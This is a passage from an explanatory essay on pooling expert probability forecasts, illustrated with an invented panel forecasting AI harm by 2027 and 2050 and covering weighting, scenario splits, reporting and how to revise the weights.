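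The standard deviation of the six forecasts grows from 1.6 percentage points for 2027 to 34 points for 2050, a 22-fold increase. In log odds, it grows from 0.32 to 2.07, about sixfold. Disagreement grows on both scales, so it doesn't grow only because the 2027 forecasts are close to zero.

A, B and C write that small accidents will lead to safety rules before a large one happens. E and F write that companies will put AI into power grids and hospitals faster than anyone can test it. Both sides kept their forecasts after reading each other's reasons, which suggests that they disagree because they have different models, not because either side lacks information. Their cruxes fit this explanation. A, B and C would change their forecasts most after a serious failure in infrastructure, and E and F after a licensing system that demonstrably works. For 2027, all six give much the same reason, that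 few AI systems yet control anything dangerous, and their small differences look like noise.

**Weights.** Suppose the panel's record on short-run questions justifies weights of 0.3 for A, 0.2 each for B and C, and 0.1 each for D, E and F. The shrinkage formula, with *L* = 3, puts 75% weight on that record for 2027 and 11% for 2050. The linear pool becomes 4.7% for 2027 and 35.0% for 2050. Relying fully on the record would have lowered the 2050 figure to 24.7%, based on questions that provide little evidence about the dispute.

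**Pool.** The analyst uses the linear pool for 2050 because the panel's forecasts rest on rival models, and for 2027 to keep the two dates consistent. The median is unstable when the panel is divided. The small change in weights that moved the linear pool for 2050 by about one point moves the median from 20% to 10%.

Suppose the panel's resolved one-year questions suggest a sharpening factor of 1.2, but the margin of error includes 1, which would mean no sharpening. The analyst then leaves the 2027 forecast as it is. The 2050 forecast also stays unsharpened, because no questions with that horizon have resolved.

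The table starts from the linear pool with equal weights and changes one thing at a time.

| Choice | 2027 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | 5.2% | 36.3% |
| Leave B's swapped answers in | 5.7% | 35.8% |
| Drop F as an outlier | 4.6% | 24.6% |
| Weight fully by track record | 4.6% | 24.7% |
| **Shrink the track-record weights by horizon (the analyst's choice)** | **4.7%** | **35.0%** |
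| Use the logarithmic pool | 4.9% | 31.8% |
| Use the median | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Sharpen by 1.5 away from 50% | 1.3% | 30.1% |
| Sharpen by 1.5 away from a base rate of 10% | 3.7% | 56.4% |

Every 2027 figure lies between 1% and 6%. The 2050 figures run from 20% to 56%, and the most extreme one comes from sharpening, the step with the least supporting evidence at that horizon.

### Combining by scenario

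The analyst can also ask the six forecasters to split their forecasts into parts. Suppose each gives the chance that AI progress up to 2030 matches the rapid scenario from the economists' survey, then the chance of the harmful event by 2050 if it does and if it does not.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress by 2030 | 5% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 75% | 95% | 39.2% |
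| Event by 2050 if progress is rapid | 25% | 25% | 55% | 60% | 90% | 99% | 59.0% |
| Event by 2050 if it is not | 5% | 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% | 19% | 9.0% |
| Event by 2050 overall | 6% | 7% | 10% | 30% | 70% | 95% | 36.3% |

Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, give a formal basis for combining the parts first. They divide events into "basic" and derived ones, pool the probabilities of the basic events, and let the results constrain the rest. Under various assumptions, the right way to pool the basic events is the linear pool or a close variant. Applying the method here, with each row averaged separately, gives 0.392 × 59.0 + 0.608 × 9.0 = 28.6%.

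That is almost eight points below the 36.3% from averaging the overall forecasts. The gap arises because the people who think rapid progress is likely also think it is more dangerous. Averaging each row separately ignores that correlation and gives A's view of what rapid progress would do as much weight as F's, although A hardly expects it to happen.

The two answers agree if the analyst reweights the forecasters within each scenario. To pool forecasts for the rapid scenario, Karger and colleagues multiplied each forecaster's original weight by the probability that person gave to the scenario. In the invented panel, this method raises the chance of the event after rapid progress from 59.0% to 82.9% and lowers the chance without rapid progress from 9.0% to 6.4%. The total is then 0.392 × 82.9 + 0.608 × 6.4 = 36.3%, the same as before.

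The choice between 28.6% and 36.3% depends on whether someone who is right about the pace of AI is more likely to be right about its dangers. If E and F expect both rapid progress and greater danger because they understand the technology better, the weights should change with the scenario. If the panel includes AI engineers who know about pace and safety regulators who know about accidents, the analyst can give each group more weight on the part it knows, which is impossible with a single overall forecast.

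Splitting the forecast also shows how much of the disagreement could be resolved by 2030. If progress is not rapid, the six forecasts become 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 19%, and most of the disagreement disappears. If it is rapid, they become 25%, 25%, 55%, 60%, 90% and 99%. Every forecast rises, but the standard deviation only falls from 34 to 29 percentage points, so forecasters would still disagree about the effects.

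How much this helps depends on where the disagreement lies. If all six had given rapid progress the same chance, learning the pace of progress would have settled none of their disagreement. The economists in the 2026 survey were close to that position, since they disagreed mostly about the effects of progress. Even then, the split can show which part of a forecast has changed. Karger and colleagues report that LEAP members who answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability than their own respondents did, but the two groups' economic forecasts differed little.

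The scenario weights must be probabilities that people actually assign to the scenarios. Central banks sometimes choose weights that make a mixture of scenarios resemble a forecast they already have. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (2026) describes such a method and warns that the weights generally don't measure how likely the scenarios are. A high weight means only that a scenario resembles the existing forecast more than the others do.

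### Reporting a divided panel

The headline "Experts see a 20% chance by 2050" would correctly report the invented panel's median. But a reader would picture six people who roughly agree, even though nobody on the panel gave a forecast between 10% and 30%.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found the same problem in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Respondents' estimates of the chance that machines could do every occupation by 2080 or 2100 formed one cluster near zero and another near 100%. The answers about every task were skewed but not split in this way. He recommends showing the range that covers the middle half of the responses alongside any combined curve. In his summary, which merges the two questions, the median respondent gives a 20% chance by 2048, while the middle half of the answers for that year runs from 1% to 60%. He has very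 high confidence in showing this range but very low confidence in choosing the median over the mean, which is a good reason to publish both.

For a yes-or-no event, a report should give every forecast or a histogram, the clusters and their reasons, and the combined figure under each reasonable method. The invented panel's report could read:

> Six people forecast the chance of a major harm event from AI. Their combined forecast is 5% by the end of 2027, with individual answers from 3% to 8%. By the end of 2050 the combined forecast is 35%, but three people say 6–10%, one says 30%, and two say 70% and 95%. Other ways of combining the 2050 answers, without sharpening, give 20–36%. The six disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve by 2030 and how dangerous rapid progress would be.

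A forecast of a quantity also needs the full pooled distribution, the between-forecaster share, and the name of the method used to combine the forecasts, because different methods can give different ranges. For the economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, Karger and colleagues report a median 10th percentile of 1.0% and a median 90th percentile of 4.0%. In the pooled distribution, which keeps the disagreement between economists, those percentiles are 0.7% and 4.6%. Both ranges are correct, but the narrower one describes a typical economist and the wider one describes the panel.

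The share matters because disagreement and individual uncertainty can change separately. In the inflation forecasts that *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) analyses, disagreement rose when inflation was below target, but each forecaster stayed as confident as before. When inflation was above target, disagreement and individual uncertainty both rose.

### When a decision needs the mean, the tail or the range

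The mean is the right summary for weighing a cost against an expected loss, as the earlier precaution example showed. Suppose a harm event would cost $100 billion and a $25 billion precaution would prevent it. The precaution is worth buying at the linear pool's probability of 35% but not at the median's 20%.

Other decisions depend on the tail of the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members about losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert forecast $70 billion for 2031 and gave a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion. An insurer setting aside reserves needs the $93 billion figure more than the median. Karger and colleagues argue similarly that governments can't simply plan for the median outcome for jobs when rapid progress could sharply reduce labour force participation.

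The range matters when waiting is possible. Suppose that paying $5 billion now would keep the precaution available until 2030, when everyone will know whether progress was rapid. The government would then spend the $25 billion only if it was. With equal weights and the scenario figures that add up to 36.3%, the expected costs in billions are:

- act now: $25
- never act: $36.3
- wait until 2030: 5 + 0.392 × 25 + 0.608 × 6.4 = $18.7

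If the analyst averages each row separately, waiting costs $20.3 billion and is still the cheapest option. The calculation assumes that no event happens before 2030 and that the precaution would work as well then as now. Waiting is cheapest because the panel's disagreement depends heavily on something that people will learn soon. If every member had said 36%, for reasons that nothing before 2050 would test, the mean would be the same but there would be no reason to wait.

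### Whether spread shows how wrong a forecast may be

If a combined forecast of 36% is calibrated, its expected Brier score is 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.23, whether all six people said 36% or their answers ranged from 6% to 95%. So the panel's agreement about 2027 is not by itself a reason to trust that forecast more than the one for 2050, where the panel disagrees. The spread shows how far a forecast could move if someone settled the dispute.

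For forecasts of quantities, *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement* (Lahiri and Sheng, 2010) shows that total uncertainty is the disagreement among forecasters plus the variability they expect from future shocks that will affect all their forecasts alike. Suppose disagreement has a variance of 0.25 at every horizon and common shocks add 0.1 a year. Disagreement then makes up 71% of the total at one year and 20% at ten. Disagreement is therefore a reasonable guide to uncertainty at short horizons in stable times, but a poor one at long horizons or when large shocks are likely.

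Old information can make forecasters agree more even as each should become less sure. In the model in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), this happens because forecasters whose information is equally out of date all drift towards the same long-run average.

In *Term Structure of Uncertainty*, Binder, McElroy and Sheng studied the European Central Bank's survey of about 60 professional forecasters. They found that individual uncertainty nearly always rose with the horizon, whereas disagreement could rise, fall or do both. Uncertainty at one and two years explained 85% to 91% of the variation in uncertainty at five years. Disagreement at one and two years explained 54% of the variation in five-year disagreement for unemployment, about 36% for inflation and only 5% for growth. An analyst therefore shouldn't estimate a panel's disagreement about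 2050 from its disagreement about 2027 and 2030.

The same survey shows that forecasters can be too confident. At the end of 2008, the average forecast for growth a year ahead was 1.2%, and the outcome was −5.5%. The forecasters' own distributions had an average variance of 0.3, or a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. Their uncertainty rose only once the recession was well under way.

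Agreement between AI forecasters can be especially misleading. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) compared human economic forecasters with a language model that answered in the roles of many different experts. The middle half of the model's answers usually spanned less than 0.001 percentage points, compared with 0.17 points or more for the humans, but the model's errors were about as large as the humans'. Hundreds of nearly identical answers count as one forecast, and their agreement is not evidence of accuracy.

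*When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, 2026) is the most direct test of whether spread is a warning sign. Seven investment approaches, all running on Google's Gemini models, forecast three-month returns for 232 assets, mostly shares, on four occasions. Ramdowar sorted the 928 results by how much the seven approaches disagreed and compared the average forecast with a forecast of no change in price.

| Disagreement among the seven | Error of the average forecast | Error of the no-change forecast |
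|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10.3 points | 9.9 points |
| Second quarter | 13.1 points | 13.1 points |
| Third quarter | 16.1 points | 15.8 points |
| Highest quarter | 21.1 points | 21.2 points |

Errors doubled from the quarter of assets with the least disagreement to the quarter with the most, but so did the errors of the no-change forecast, which ignores the advisers. Disagreement was identifying assets whose prices move a lot, which anyone could have found from past prices. Picking the quarter of assets whose past prices had moved least gave an average error of 8.0 points, compared with 10.3 for the quarter with the least disagreement, although almost all of that advantage came from one of the four occasions.

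The apparent value of agreement also depended on how the approaches were combined. When at least six of the seven agreed on the direction, their average got the direction right 53% of the time, compared with 44% when fewer agreed. When the analyst took a majority vote instead, accuracy with less agreement rose to 54%, and the advantage of broad agreement disappeared.

The study has clear limits as a guide to forecasting AI. It covers one system over four overlapping periods, and Ramdowar founded the company that sells the system. The average forecast was usually close to zero, so its errors had to resemble those of the no-change forecast. The test is still worth copying. Before treating a wide spread as a sign of a bad forecast, an analyst should check whether a simple baseline also does worse on the same questions.

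The spread of forecasts doesn't show the direction of an error either. *Reading the Room with AI* (2026) found that when US central bankers' growth projections were further apart, public measures of uncertainty were higher, but the spread didn't indicate whether growth would turn out above or below private forecasters' median.

Researchers also disagree about how wide a range to publish around a combined forecast. The usual method bases the range on the past errors of the average forecast. Lahiri, Peng and Sheng (2021), in *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity*, argue that a policymaker should instead use the uncertainty of a forecaster picked at random, which also includes the disagreement among forecasters. If the average is typically wrong by 1 point and individual forecasts typically lie 0.75 points from the average, the typical error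 of a randomly picked forecaster is √(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25 points.

The narrower range is reasonable for someone who will act on the average and has a long record of its errors. Without such a record, as with forecasts for 2050, the wider range is better.

### Judging someone else's combined forecast

Published forecasts rarely include all the individual answers, but many faults can still be detected from the summary. For example, critics found the error in LEAP's 23% figure for rapid progress by comparing the headline with the question's wording.

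| Possible fault | Symptom |
|---|---|
| The summary changes the question | The headline gives a "chance", but the question asked for a share of people, a date or a best guess |
| One number hides a split | The mean and median are far apart, or hardly anyone's forecast is near the headline figure |
| The analyst used different methods for different dates | The combined chance falls as the deadline gets later |
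| The range leaves out disagreement | The combined range is no wider than a typical member's, although the members' medians are far apart |
| The analyst cut off the tails | A high percentile falls exactly on a round number |
| The analyst left out people who answered "never" | The combined curve reaches 100%, or covers fewer people than the survey did |
| The analyst extended an average yearly risk | The yearly risk implied for 2090 is the same as for next year, although members disagree about it |
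| Undisclosed sharpening | The combined figure is more extreme than every individual forecast |
| The track record favours fast forecasters | Most of the scored questions resolved "yes" before their deadline |
| Scenario weights aren't probabilities | The weights come from matching another forecast, and nobody on the panel stated them |
| Copies count as separate people | Many AI personas give almost the same answer, and the report treats their number as evidence |
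| Recruitment decides the answer | Removing one group hardly changes the near forecast but changes the distant one a lot |

Good research sometimes cuts off the tail too. Karger and colleagues capped extreme growth rates at 10% so that a few outliers wouldn't dominate the pooled variance. The 90th percentile of the AI specialists' pooled forecast reached that cap, and some experts had forecast much faster growth. The cap is sensible for comparing variances, but readers can't use the result to estimate the chance of growth above 10%.

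A symptom is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove there is a mistake. The mean and median of forecasts for a rare disaster will differ even on a panel without distinct camps, because a few high answers pull up the mean. A combined figure more extreme than any individual forecast can be justified if the analyst can show that the members had separate evidence.

### Revising the weights as nearer questions resolve

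The analyst should write the revision schedule before any results arrive, because someone who chooses when to revise after seeing the results can steer the long-run forecast. For the invented panel, a schedule with equal starting weights could look like this.

| Date | What people will know | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| End of each year | Results on benchmarks and adoption | Score every forecaster on all questions due to have an answer by then, including open ones, and recalculate the shrunken weights |
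| End of 2027 | Whether the harm event has happened | If it has, the 2050 question is settled. If not, the combined forecast for 2050 falls from 36.3% to 32.9% |
| End of 2030 | Whether AI progress was rapid | Replace each overall forecast with the person's forecast for the scenario that happened, then adjust the weights |
| After any large surprise | That most of the panel was wrong in the same direction | Ask everyone for new forecasts |

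If the event doesn't happen in 2027, the weights should hardly change. The six forecasters gave probabilities between 92% and 97% that it wouldn't, so the likelihood ratio between A and F is only 1.05. The forecast falls mainly because each person has to remove the probability they had put on 2027 from their probability for 2050.

The result in 2030 is much more informative. If progress is rapid and the analyst updates the weights fully by Bayes' rule, F's weight rises from 17% to 40% and A's falls to 2%, giving a combined forecast of 82.9%. Equal weights give 59.0%. An analyst who thinks that being right about pace is only loosely related to being right about danger might move a quarter of the way from equal weights to the full update, which gives 65%. If progress isn't rapid, the same rule gives 8.3%.

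That choice affects today's forecast. With a 39.2% chance of rapid progress, forecasts of 65% with rapid progress and 8.3% without it average 30.5%, not 36.3%. An analyst who publishes 36.3% while planning to move the weights only a quarter of the way expects the published forecast to fall. The rule for combining the scenarios now should therefore match the rule for 2030.

Changing the weights can't correct a combined forecast when nearly everyone underestimated progress. In LEAP's fourth wave, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming benchmark, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported that results on the benchmark had outpaced most near-term forecasts. In such cases it is better to ask the experts again, as the institute did when it repeated its question about AI's effect on society by 2040.

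While waiting for questions to resolve, analysts can look for other signs of skill. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) review measures for tournaments whose questions won't resolve for years. Some are "intersubjective" measures, which, like reciprocal scoring, compare each person's answers with other people's. On the invented panel's 2050 question, these would favour C and D, whose forecasts are nearest the median, but a forecast between two camps isn't evidence that the forecaster knows which camp is right.
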